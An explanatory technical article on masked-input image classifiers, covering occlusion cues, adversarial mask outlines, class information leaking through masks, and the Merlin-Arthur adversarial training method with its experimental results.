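One clue to a cut edge is a *T-junction*, a point where one contour stops against another that continues past it. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* lists T-junctions among the local cues that people may use to recognise occlusion. When a grey mask cuts across a white stroke, both sides of the stroke stop at the mask's edge and form T-junctions. If the mask is black on a black page, its edge is invisible and no T-junctions form.

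People also apparently infer from a complete visible boundary that nothing is missing. Gerbino reproduces drawings by the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Metzger in which four slanting lines touch a rectangle. If the lines are isolated, they seem to continue behind the rectangle and form a cross. If each line is part of a closed shape, such as a triangle, the impression disappears.

People can still get this wrong. The five squares have complete outlines too, yet viewers join them into an E when the cover is in the right place. In another demonstration, viewers who cover the irregular middle of a figure with a pencil see a perfect triangle, even though they have just seen the irregularity. People tend to fill in hidden parts to make simple shapes, so a classifier that copied them would sometimes be confidently wrong about the hidden part.

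Researchers have built networks that assign edges to objects. In *Object Segmentation and Binding Within a Biologically-Based Neural Network Model of Depth-from-Occlusion*, Sajda and Finkel (1992) described an early network that joined related pieces of contour and gave each a "figure direction", the side on which the object lies. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer network on a version of Bregman's picture. The network had learned to name handwritten digits partly covered by a moving noise pattern. Without retraining it, they froze the pattern in some images and replaced it with blank gaps in others.

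The network classified more digits correctly when the cover was visible. The visible cover lowered accuracy on the network's first pass through the image and raised it only after feedback connections had adjusted the processing. Blank gaps might have lowered accuracy because they were unfamiliar, so Salehi and colleagues also tested gaps in a regular grid, on backgrounds of random colours. Accuracy on these equally unfamiliar images was high.

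This supports the idea that a network can use cut edges if it can recognise them as cuts. But the network had to assign every image to one of ten digits, and the researchers didn't select gaps to make one digit look like another. So the experiment doesn't show whether the network would reject a fragment of an 8 that looks like a 3.

Results from letters and digits may not carry over to photographs of solid objects. According to *Visual and haptic cues in processing occlusion*, letters are flat shapes that people recognise automatically, so the visual system might complete them differently from other things.

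### Disguised covers and pasted fragments

Although a mask can't create blank page, a physical cover can imitate it. Suppose someone sticks wall-coloured tape over the left side of an 8 painted on a wall. The covered strokes now look like bare wall, and every visible edge has visible pixels on both sides, so the image passes the boundary test and the classifier labels it "3".

If the tape matches the wall perfectly, the photograph is identical to one of a real 3, and no test on that image alone can tell the two apart. Real tape might leave a seam or a shadow, and a second camera could show that it lies in front of the wall, but the guarantee against masks no longer holds. People have the same weakness, as Gerbino notes that in some displays viewers cannot see the larger object until someone adds a visible cover.

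An even easier attack, for someone who can edit the image, is to cut out a fragment and paste it onto a new background. The right half of an 8 on a clean page is arguably a 3, since a digit is defined by its shape and nothing remains hidden. But in a photograph, a cat's tail pasted onto sand could have a complete outline and pass for a snake, although the picture contains no snake.

Some training methods may make networks more vulnerable to this. To train their network on photographs, Salehi and colleagues placed cut-out animals on unrelated moving backgrounds, and the network learned to name 87% of the animals in new composites. Such images are useful because the developer knows exactly where each outline lies. But a network trained on many of them could learn to accept an outline even when the object doesn't fit its surroundings, and it would then probably accept a pasted fragment too.

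### Classes that an outline does not separate

A boundary requirement makes little sense for smoke, grass or water, which have no definite edge. It also causes problems when the frame crops an object. If half a dog is outside the frame, its body stops at the image border just as it would at a cut edge. A classifier that required a complete boundary would abstain on many ordinary photographs.

Other classes have clear outlines that don't help to tell them apart. A horse and a zebra have similar silhouettes, and the evidence against a zebra is inside the outline, in a visible flank without stripes. Like the dark segment in a 3, the plain flank shows that something is absent where the other class would have it.

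### Fragments that people recognise

People can often name an object without seeing most of its boundary. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest images that people still recognise. They repeatedly cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object (*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, 2020). A crop can cut through the object on every side, so a rule requiring a complete outline would reject images that people name correctly.

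Far fewer people recognised the image after one further reduction. The *recognition gap* is the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognise the largest unrecognisable one, so shares of 90% and 20% give a gap of 0.7. Ullman and colleagues found an average gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms.

Precision also drops sharply for the clock digits. Together, the three segments that identify a 3 have a precision of 1. Hiding the lower-right one reduces the precision to 1/2, hiding the middle one to 1/3, and hiding the dark upper-left one to 1/6. Each segment in a minimal set excludes some alternative, so hiding any of them makes that alternative possible again. Minimal photographs may work in the same way, although a further crop or a lower resolution can also make a detail too unclear to identify.

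The gap for algorithms is small partly because of how the researchers chose the images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix in which a machine selected the crops. On those crops, a neural network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops for minimal patches defined by an algorithm. Networks evidently rely on critical details too, though not always the ones people need.

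Those details also tend to be close together. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that, even for a dataset with little texture, the features that networks needed for reliable object recognition spanned at most about 4% to 5% of the image. An area that small often leaves out the part of the boundary that distinguishes one class from another.

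Some small fragments are still good evidence on their own. A crop with a horse's eye, ear and mane fits few other objects, whereas every stroke of a clock-face 3 also occurs in an 8. The recognition rates for minimal images measure how often people name the right object from a piece of it. To find out which pieces a classifier can safely accept, researchers would also have to search photographs of other animals for crops that look like a horse.

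## How the outline of a mask can carry the class

A mask can make a classifier predict an object that isn't in the image, because the boundary between visible and hidden pixels has its own shape and position. The shape can resemble the object, and if the classifier and the mask selector were trained together, the position can encode the class.

### A cat cut from a black image

Wäldchen and colleagues cut a cat shape from an all-black image. The visible pixels inside the shape all have a brightness of 0, and noise gives each hidden pixel around it a random brightness between 0 and 1. Neighbouring pixels are therefore identical inside the cat but differ by 1/3 on average outside it. A filter that responds to such differences produces a sharp border along the cat's outline, which the rest of the network processes like the border of any other object.

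The error lies in how the rule treats hidden pixels. A fair test of the visible pixels would fill the gaps with whatever real images contain around such pixels. In other words, it would draw the hidden pixels from P(hidden | visible). Independent noise replaces this with a product of separate probabilities,

p(y₁) · p(y₂) · p(y₃) · …

with one factor for each hidden pixel y, so a pixel's neighbours have no influence on it. In real photographs, black regions usually have more black around them. Wäldchen and colleagues make this point about the masks that drew a bird's head. A realistic fill would probably have been black as well, and the head would have disappeared.

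### Outlines that pass for almost any class

The cat example is an illustration, but Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the same attack on real classifiers in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*. They searched for a white shape on a black background that would make a network name a chosen class. A selector could produce the same picture by keeping that shape from a blank white image and filling the rest with black.

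They described each outline as a sum of waves, called a Fourier series:

F(t) = Σ cₖ · e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

As t goes from 0 to 2π, the point F(t) travels once around the outline. The coefficient c₀ sets the shape's position, c₁ and c₋₁ produce an ellipse, and the remaining terms add finer detail, so a larger K allows a more intricate outline. A second formula counts how many times the outline winds around each pixel, which is once for pixels inside a simple shape and zero for pixels outside. The picture changes smoothly with the coefficients, so the search can keep adjusting them in the direction that raises the network's score for the target class.

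For the class "ice bear", confidence rose from 1.14% at K = 5 to 98.86% at K = 25, where 51 coefficients define the shape. Wang and colleagues repeated the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on seven networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. With K above 20, most of the networks assigned the chosen class to the shapes more than 96% of the time. The attack was least successful on a Swin transformer, where it worked about 90% of the time.

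These conditions favour the attacker because white on black is the strongest possible contrast, the shape can take up the whole frame, and the search had full access to the network. The networks were also standard classifiers that had to name a class. Some answers were reasonable, since people can recognise the shape for "tench" as a fish. The shape for "golden retriever" is more abstract and seems to work through details such as the contours of ears and paws. Even so, the experiment shows that a blank region and a free choice of outline are enough to obtain nearly any class from a standard classifier.

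Wang and colleagues also used their shapes as masks on photographs, searching for the smallest mask that kept the classification correct. A mask showing 3.95% of a photograph was enough for "racket", and one showing 1.68% was enough for "candle". At higher settings of K, the masks sometimes grew thin tails into irrelevant background. Wang and colleagues attribute these tails partly to the search procedure but mainly to the network treating the outline itself as meaningful, and they recommend a moderate K of about 6. Applying the finished mask to a blank white image would test this explanation. If the network still classifies the image as "racket", the classification depends at least partly on the outline.

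In a third experiment, they placed a white patch over a person in a photograph and optimised only its outline, so that an object detector would miss the person. In the comparison they show, a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left the detector's confidence between 93.2% and 94.9%. The optimised shape cut it to 15.9%. The attack also worked on two other detectors and grew stronger with K across 140 photographs.

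The size of the covered area can't explain that difference. The detector may not have been reacting to the outline itself, though, because changing a patch's outline also changes which parts of the body it covers. The white shapes on black are cleaner evidence of the outline's effect, since they contain only an outline.

### Random masks

Even a random mask can change a classifier's answer. The flatworm whose label changed to "crossword puzzle" comes from a larger test in which Jain and colleagues covered 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, a ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look rather like a grid of black squares.

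They also measured how close in meaning each changed answer was to the original. By the time a quarter of the photograph was black, most of the ResNet's changed answers had little to do with the picture. The network also changed its answers quickly when the least important squares were removed first, so the loss of useful pixels can't be the main cause. A small vision transformer that left out the hidden tiles mostly kept its original answers or gave related ones.

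This bias also affects explanations. LIME is a widely used method that hides regions of an image in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the classifier's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours for the hidden regions. For the ResNet, the regions LIME marked as important agreed between colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

### Codes between a selector and a classifier

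A helpful selector sees the whole image, so it can choose masks that depend on the image's class, whereas random masks are unrelated to the class. If the selector and the classifier train together, with a reward for correct answers, training can produce a code in which the choice of mask stands for the class.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands. Suppose there are 100 of each, all containing both sea and sky. The selector shows only the sea in boat photographs and only the sky in island photographs. The classifier learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and completeness is 100%. But the precision of each feature is 50%, because sea and sky are equally common in both classes. The classifier relies on which feature the selector chose, so a hostile selector could fool it by showing the sky in a boat photograph. The training method in the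 next section is based on this idea.

The same thing happened in an experiment with census records. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, let the selector show it one column per person, and penalised the selector for showing the sex column. When there was no hostile selector, the selector switched to showing the education column for men and the working hours column for women. The classifier could then tell men from women by which column it received.

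In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a published method called L2X on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and let its selector show the classifier a single pixel of each image. The classifier named 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel's value reveals very little about the digit, but its position can encode the class, since the selector has 784 pixels to choose from and only ten digits to encode.

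Jethani and colleagues also prove that joint training rewards encoding the class in the mask. If the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and each visible pixel is penalized, then the optimal solution for the selector and classifier is a code that shows at most one pixel. Showing no pixels can also signal a class, and in one of their jointly trained systems, the selector marked some digits by leaving almost nothing or nothing visible.

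To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the class. The positions of the hidden pixels therefore didn't help predict the label, so the evaluator had no code to learn. The table shows how well the original classifiers and EVAL-X identified digits from the same selected pixels. In REAL-X, the researchers' own method, the classifier also learns from random masks. BASE-X uses the same optimisation but trains its classifier together with the selector. A network given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy.

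| Method | Classifier's training | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | on random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it mainly isolates the effect of joint training. INVASE is harder to interpret because its selector chose much the same pixels for every digit. The L2X result is close to a worst case because Jethani and colleagues used the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the whole-image network, which favours masks that encode the class.

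The evaluator was trained on random masks that leave about 392 pixels visible, give or take a few dozen, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in its training. This hardly matters for L2X, because no classifier could identify most digits from one pixel unless the choice of pixel encoded the class, but it makes the middle scores less certain. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with models trained separately on particular subsets of the input and found similar results.

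REAL-X still lost about seven points. Its classifier and the evaluator had the same kind of training, so a mask that shows real evidence should work about equally well for both. The selector presumably found some masks that worked better for its own classifier than for the evaluator.

Coarser masks did not prevent the problem. Jethani and colleagues trained the same methods to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, with selectors that could show only whole blocks of pixels. L2X reached 75.0% with its own classifier and 54.0% with the evaluator, and the other two jointly trained methods did slightly worse on the evaluator. About half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart and the test set had only 300 images, so the evaluator scores are barely distinguishable from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays and almost always put those from REAL-X first.

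### Information in the mask itself

A mask can also give away the class without joint training. Information theory makes it possible to separate what the mask contributes from what the visible pixels contribute. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked input, and let I(A; B) be the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

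The left side is all the information the masked input carries about the class. The first term on the right is what the input adds once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third subtracts whatever the mask reveals about the class that can't be recovered from the masked input. With a constant fill colour, a network can usually detect which pixels are hidden, so the third term is close to zero and nearly everything the mask reveals reaches the classifier.

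*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports these quantities for eight explanation methods, with the dataset's average colour as the fill. A network trained on the masks alone extracted almost as much information about the class as one trained on the masked images. The masks probably follow the outlines of objects, so a mask around a bird would show the bird's shape even if every pixel inside it were the same colour.

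The leak affects a common test of explanation methods, in which researchers mask every image according to the method and then train a new classifier on the masked images. High accuracy is supposed to show that the method kept the important pixels, but the classifier may have learned to infer the class from the shape of the masks. Jain and colleagues found that retraining helped, but they used random masks, which contain no information about the class. When the masks come from an explanation method, the network can learn to use the leak during retraining.

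### Connect Four

One way to avoid the fill problem is to use data in which "unknown" is an ordinary value. Wäldchen and colleagues used Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. They trained networks to choose moves, hiding the colours of some pieces throughout training. Each network received three grids, one for each player's pieces and one for the free fields. Hiding a piece's colour set its entry in both colour grids to zero, but the third grid still marked the field as occupied, so an unknown piece never looked like an empty field.

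Networks trained with colours hidden played less well, although this setting has no obvious equivalent of cut-out shapes. Against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games, a network trained with all the colours visible won 93.6% of its games, one trained with up to half of them hidden won 66.0%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%. For many positions, the last network's choices became essentially random once more than half of the colours were missing. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on partial inputs should have an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong one.

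Explanations could be misleading even when the network was familiar with gaps in its input. In 500 positions where the network had found a winning move, the natural explanation was the three pieces that the move completed. A search for a few pieces that would preserve the move often picked other pieces, which led the network to the right move for a different reason. The search could also partially reveal a piece's colour, using values between 0 and 1. These values nearly always preserved the move, but rounding them to fully visible or fully hidden sometimes changed it.

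### Choosing what goes in the gaps

No pixel value in a photograph naturally means "unknown". Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, argue that every way of removing evidence from a photograph adds some new evidence. A green fill can suggest grass and make "giraffe" more likely. The table compares the main removal methods. Most of its entries follow from how each method works rather than from experiments.

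| Hidden pixels | Cut-out shapes | Codes | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | possible in plain regions of another colour | possible | the colour can suggest a class |
| Random noise | possible in any plain region | possible | looks like no real scene |
| Strong blur | blocked inside plain regions | possible | large, smooth objects survive |
| Interpolation from visible neighbours | blocked inside plain regions | harder | can paint background over a hidden part |
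| Content from an image generator | mostly blocked | harder | restores the usual background |
| Tiles left out of a transformer | only coarse shapes | possible | does not work for convolutional networks |

Changing the fill at random is an easy improvement. When Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to pick masks, they used a blurred copy of the photograph half of the time and a random colour with added noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to one fill. They report that this produced much better masks. However, a black cat-shaped region stands out against almost any random colour, so varying the colour does little to hide the shape of a cut-out.

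Blur works better in that case, because a blurred black image is still black and the cat never appears. But blur doesn't hide everything. Dabkowski and Gal point to seashores and mountains, which consist mostly of large, smooth areas and stay recognisable. Interpolation also leaves a plain region plain, and added noise makes the filled area harder to spot. ROAD, a test designed to limit leakage through the mask, uses this kind of noisy fill. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers alongside the standard tests. Its proposed explanation method scored best under ROAD on all three, in line with its other results, so correcting for the leak doesn't always overturn a ranking.

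An image generator comes closest to the realistic fill that would remove the cat and the bird's head. It has the same drawback here as with the ships, where it paints the water back in and so hides a classifier's reliance on the water.

Leaving tiles out of a transformer's input removes the need to choose a fill colour, but each remaining tile keeps its position, so the network still receives a coarse version of the mask. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. The position of one visible tile could encode any of 196 classes, and the positions of two could encode any of 19,110, far more than ImageNet has. Nothing in the training of the transformer that Jain and colleagues tested would have encouraged such a code, but a transformer trained together with a selector might learn one. Jain and colleagues also found that a ResNet retrained with half of the squares blacked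 out at random became much less sensitive to masks, so convolutional networks can gain part of the transformer's advantage.

These repairs conflict with the boundary check, because a fill that blends in also conceals the cut edges. Giving the network the mask as a separate input avoids that conflict, but it also shows the network the mask's whole outline. If the masks were random during training, their outlines would at least carry no information about the class. No one has tested whether this would be enough against a selector that searches for weaknesses.

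### Limiting the shape of the mask

Developers can also restrict the mask instead of the fill. Dabkowski and Gal show why this is necessary when mask values can fall between 0 and 1. A mask that darkened a photograph almost imperceptibly stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. Such a mask alters pixels as an ordinary adversarial attack does. Requiring each pixel to be either fully visible or fully hidden rules this out, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values discourages ragged edges.

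Smoothness helps less against cut-out shapes. The ice bear needed a detailed outline, but Wang and colleagues obtained "tench" with K = 10, a fairly simple one. A rule that the visible pixels must form one connected region would not have excluded their shapes either, because each is a single closed outline.

A rectangular mask can't draw a cat, but its position can still carry a code. A window of 14 by 14 pixels fits into a digit image in 225 places, and ten are enough to name every digit. Dabkowski and Gal remove the position as well when they score explanations. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the selected region, enlarge it to the size of a full image and give it to the classifier. If a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the classifier's confidence in the class, the score is

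s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where lower is better. A rectangle covering 20% of the image with a confidence of 80% scores about −1.4. For a cat-shaped region of a black image, the rectangle is just black. If it covers half the image and the confidence in "cat" is 0.1%, the score is about 6.2. The enlargement ignores the rectangle's proportions, so a long, thin one stretches the picture, and a selector could conceivably use the stretching as a signal. A fixed size would prevent that.

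Mask shape matters more when a classifier requires object boundaries. To show both sides of a cat's outline with as few pixels as possible, a selector has to reveal either a cat-shaped region slightly larger than the cat or a narrow band along its edge. A classifier trained only on such masks could learn to classify the mask's outline and ignore the animal, and a hostile selector could then fool it by cutting the same outline from an image of a plain wall. Rectangles big enough to hold the whole cat would avoid this but would show more background. A developer could check for the problem by training a second network on the masks alone and testing whether it predicts the class much more often than chance.

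## Training against a hostile mask selector

A second network trained on the masks can detect a code, but only after the classifier has learned it. Wäldchen and colleagues have a hostile selector attack the classifier throughout training, to try to keep codes and misleading fragments from ever working. They reward the classifier for relying on pixels that the hostile selector can't find in images of another class, without specifying which pixels count as evidence.

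### Three players and a limit of k pixels

Merlin, the helpful selector, and Morgana, the hostile one, each receive an image and its true class and select the pixels to pass to Arthur, the classifier. Arthur receives the masked image without a label for which selector produced it.

Each selector may leave at most k pixels visible. Without this limit, Merlin could show the whole image every time, and its choice would explain nothing. With k = 64, a digit image of 784 pixels has about 10⁹⁵ possible masks. Neither selector can try them all, so Wäldchen and colleagues use two approximations.

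One approximation runs a separate search for each image. It lets each mask value vary between 0 and 1, with the values adding up to at most k, and improves them over up to 200 steps with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method for problems with such limits. It then makes the k pixels with the highest values visible and hides the rest. The other approximation is a U-Net, a type of network whose output is the same size as its input image. It produces a mask in one pass, but it has to generalise from its training images.

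### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing. Let p_c be the probability that Arthur gives to the true class on a masked input, and p₀ the probability of "don't know". The two losses are

L_Merlin = −log(p_c)

L_Morgana = −log(p₀ + p_c)

Arthur is trained to reduce both L_Merlin and L_Morgana. Merlin picks the mask that minimizes L_Merlin, and Morgana picks the mask that maximizes L_Morgana.

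The published formula for L_Morgana closes the bracket too early and reads −log(p₀) + p_c. That would make the loss rise as Arthur became more confident in the right class, and it contradicts the accompanying text, which describes the total probability of the two acceptable answers. The later loss used by Turan and colleagues looks different but comes to the same thing. If a and b are the network's raw scores for the true class and for "don't know", they take the ordinary loss for whichever score is higher and subtract log(1 + e^−|a − b|). Since

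max(a, b) + log(1 + e^−|a − b|) = log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

the result is again −log(p₀ + p_c).

For example, suppose Morgana hides the left side of an 8, and Arthur answers "3" with 70% probability, "8" with 10% and "don't know" with 20%. The acceptable answers add up to 30%, so L_Morgana is −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. If training moves 65 percentage points from "3" to "don't know", the loss falls to 0.05. Moving them to "8" would lower it by the same amount, so abstaining isn't penalized on Morgana's masks. On Merlin's masks, abstaining leads to a high loss. If Arthur sees a real 3 and gives "3" only 10% and "don't know" 85%, L_Merlin is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30.

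Arthur's total loss combines the two:

L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, Morgana has no influence, and at 1, Arthur can reach a perfect score by always abstaining. Wäldchen and colleagues chose values above 0.5 to favour soundness, including 0.75 for digits. The example commands in their published code set gamma to 2, outside this range. The code may add γ · L_Morgana to an unweighted L_Merlin, so that 2 would correspond to 2/3 in the formula above, but this is worth checking before repeating the experiments.

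### One round of training

Arthur first learns to classify whole images in the usual way. The selectors then join, and each round has four steps:

1. Merlin and Morgana each pick a mask for every image in a batch.
2. Arthur's weights take a small step that reduces L.
3. If the selectors are U-Nets, Merlin's weights take a step that reduces L_Merlin, and Morgana's take a step that increases L_Morgana.
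4. After a full pass through the training set, Arthur trains on the unmasked images again.

The published pseudocode puts a minus sign in both selectors' steps, which would make Morgana cooperate, but the text makes clear that Morgana maximises its loss. The last step presumably preserves Arthur's ability to classify whole images.

Choosing the k highest values is a discrete step that gives a U-Net no useful gradient. The U-Nets therefore train on the soft masks, which have values between 0 and 1, while Arthur trains on the final masks.

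These steps disrupt the boat-and-island code. Once Morgana exploits the code, Arthur can lower its loss by abstaining on both sky and sea. Merlin can then lower its own loss only by showing part of a boat or an island.

### Why the pressure should favour boundary pixels

The same sequence should occur with a 3 and an 8. At first, Merlin can show the strokes of a 3 and get the right answer. Morgana then shows the matching strokes of an 8, so Arthur learns to abstain when he sees those strokes. To get an answer again, Merlin has to add something that no 8 contains, such as the blank page to the left of the strokes. This works only if Arthur can tell the page from the fill.

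In the clock-digit example, suppose the selectors may show k of the seven segments, and Arthur answers only when the visible segments fit a single digit. Soundness is then 100% against every mask, but completeness depends on k. With k = 1, completeness is 10%, because only the 2 can be identified, from its unlit lower-right segment. It rises to 70% with two segments, 80% with three and 100% with four.

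Wäldchen and colleagues also hold that "hiding parts of an object should not convince the classifier of a different class", but they did not measure boundary coverage, so their experiments don't show whether Merlin chose pixels on both sides of an edge more often than other pixels, or whether Arthur needed them.

There are also reasons to expect only a partial preference for boundaries. Once the visible pixels are enough for Arthur to classify the image, showing more of the outline doesn't help Merlin's objective, and both selectors incur a small penalty for each visible pixel. When two classes each have strokes that the other lacks, the ink alone can be enough to tell them apart. In photographs, the most reliable pixels for classification may be inside the object, like a zebra's stripes, or outside it.

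### Tests on pairs of digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, with one classifier separating 2s from 4s and another separating 6s from 9s. They compared several ways of implementing the two selectors, Merlin and Morgana: a search for both, U-Nets for both, and a U-Net for Merlin with a search for Morgana.

The precision of Merlin's features was measured by finding other MNIST images with the same values at the selected pixels and counting how many belonged to the same class. One feature taken from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one taken from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s. The images also had to match at any blank pixels Merlin selected, so blank areas could contribute to a feature's precision.

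With larger masks, completeness and soundness guaranteed a precision close to the measured precision. The guarantee was much weaker with very small masks, partly because Arthur tended to stop classifying one of the two digits. It was closest to the measured precision when both selectors used the same method. In the hybrid, Merlin had to apply what it had learned to new images, while Morgana could search each test image directly, so the guarantee understated the quality of the features.

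These pairs don't test the case that matters most for boundary evidence, because Merlin can find distinctive ink for all four digits. Between a 2 and a 4, only the 2 has a curved top and a flat base, and only the 4 has an upright stroke. A 6 and a 9 have their loops at opposite ends. Training on 3s and 8s would be a harder test, because hiding part of an 8 can leave all the ink of a 3.

### Five digits with and without Morgana

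A second experiment used the digits 1 to 5 and compared training with and without Morgana. The researchers wanted to know how much of Arthur's accuracy came from the selected pixels and how much from the fact that Merlin had selected them. Their measure, *cooperative information*, is

I_coop = max(0, H(class | feature) − [H_b(P_e) + P_e · log(n − 1)])

where n is the number of classes and P_e is Arthur's error rate on Merlin's masks. The first term, H(class | feature), is the uncertainty about the class of a random image that contains the feature. The expression in square brackets is the most uncertainty that Arthur can have left if it makes errors at the rate P_e, according to a result called Fano's inequality. H_b is the binary entropy,

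H_b(p) = −p · log(p) − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

which is largest when p is 1/2.

Suppose each feature occurs equally often in all five digits, so that it leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the digit, and Arthur is still wrong only 5% of the time. The expression in brackets is then 0.39 bits, so at least 1.93 bits must have reached Arthur through Merlin's choice of mask.

Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the masks became smaller, even though the features became less informative, because Merlin and Arthur had learned a code. With Morgana, and with a soundness error below 5%, cooperative information fell to zero even for small masks and Merlin's features were highly informative, but the error rate for small masks was higher.

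A value of zero doesn't prove that no code remains, because the formula gives only a lower bound. The bound also falls automatically as Arthur makes more mistakes, and it is always zero at an 80% error rate, the rate expected from random guessing among five digits. The low uncertainty of the features is better evidence that training with Morgana worked.

Hiding strokes could turn one digit in this set into another, since the upright stroke of a 4 can pass for a 1. The published results are averages over all five digits, so they don't show how Arthur performed on that pair.

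### Hiding the real reason

The census experiment tested whether training with Morgana also defeats a deliberate attempt to hide the basis of a decision. Without a hostile selector, Merlin had been penalized for showing the sex column, so it signaled a person's sex through its choice of other columns. Wäldchen and colleagues repeated the experiment with γ = 0.67 and required a soundness of at least 90%.

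Under the same penalty, Merlin again showed the sex column, and completeness was high. Raising the penalty from 3.5 to 10 made Merlin hide the column, but completeness dropped to 45%. The classifier could no longer sort people by sex undetected.

This test left out two columns, marital status and relationship, that are closely linked to sex. With the columns restored and the higher penalty kept, completeness recovered to 71%, mainly through the relationship column, which has values such as "husband". Training against Morgana removes arbitrary codes but not real correlations. In a photograph, water would remain usable evidence for a boat if few other classes appeared with water.

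### Keeping the game stable

Training can become unstable because Arthur and Morgana optimize the same loss in opposite directions. Over ten runs on the digits, most selector designs gave consistent results with large masks, but results varied much more with small ones. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that small masks force a trade-off between completeness and soundness, and the players move back and forth between the two. Giving Morgana's loss more weight made training steadier.

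Once Arthur is hard to fool, a U-Net in Morgana's role gets little useful feedback and its masks deteriorate. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the U-Net is slow to exploit it. In these experiments it also learned at one hundredth of Merlin's rate. A separate search on each image can find a new weakness immediately.

The researchers tried to fix this with one U-Net per class, each trained to make Arthur predict that network's class for any image. Merlin used the network for the true class, and Morgana used whichever of the others was most convincing. They expected this to be more stable, because every network would still have a useful training objective when Arthur was sound. Training was considerably less stable, possibly because each network had to help Arthur classify some images correctly and make it misclassify others.

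### House numbers and photographs

*Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, a short 2023 paper by Turan, describes an early test on colour photographs. The Street View House Numbers dataset contains pictures of house numbers with digits in different positions. Turan trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier to detect whether a picture contained a 1, then compared Merlin's masks with hand-drawn boxes around the digits. Turan measured their overlap by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the mask and the box divided by the total area they cover together.

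Turan reports that the masks picked out the right regions but gives no figure for the overlap, and calls the results preliminary. Even a high overlap would not show whether the masks covered the digit's boundary. If a mask shows 400 pixels inside a box of 800, the overlap is 0.5 whether those pixels follow the digit's outline or fill its middle.

MATH+'s *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers Interpretable Neural Networks through Interactive Proof Systems* describes a follow-up project that ran from January 2024 to March 2026. Judging by its publication list, *Neural Concept Verifier* was the project's only later paper to extend the method to new image datasets. In it, Turan and colleagues trained a pixel-based version of the method as a baseline, with a ResNet-18 as Arthur, U-Nets as the selectors and γ = 0.5. The CLEVR-Hans datasets contain computer-generated scenes of simple objects such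 as cubes and spheres, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Completeness | Soundness | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 1,500 (9.2%) | 96.59% | 99.99% | 97.87% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 1,500 (9.2%) | 97.61% | 99.88% | 98.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 (3.1%) | 15.27% | 96.31% | 81.45% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 (2.0%) | 35.06% | 99.65% | 76.01% |

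The method nearly matched an ordinary network on the artificial scenes but not on photographs. The photograph experiments also differed in other ways that could explain part of the gap: Merlin could show a much smaller share of each image, there were far more classes, and the ordinary networks were larger ResNet-50s. The masks were also hard to interpret. Turan and colleagues describe them as diffuse, often covering whole objects or irrelevant background.

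Their solution lets the selectors choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, scores how well the image matches each of 10,000 words and short phrases. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the image from them. Completeness rose to 83.32% on CIFAR-100 and 67.04% on ImageNet, with soundness above 99.9% on both.

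The concept version also gives the clearest measurement of Morgana's effect. When Turan and colleagues set γ to 0, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Soundness recovered quickly once γ was above 0, while completeness hardly changed.

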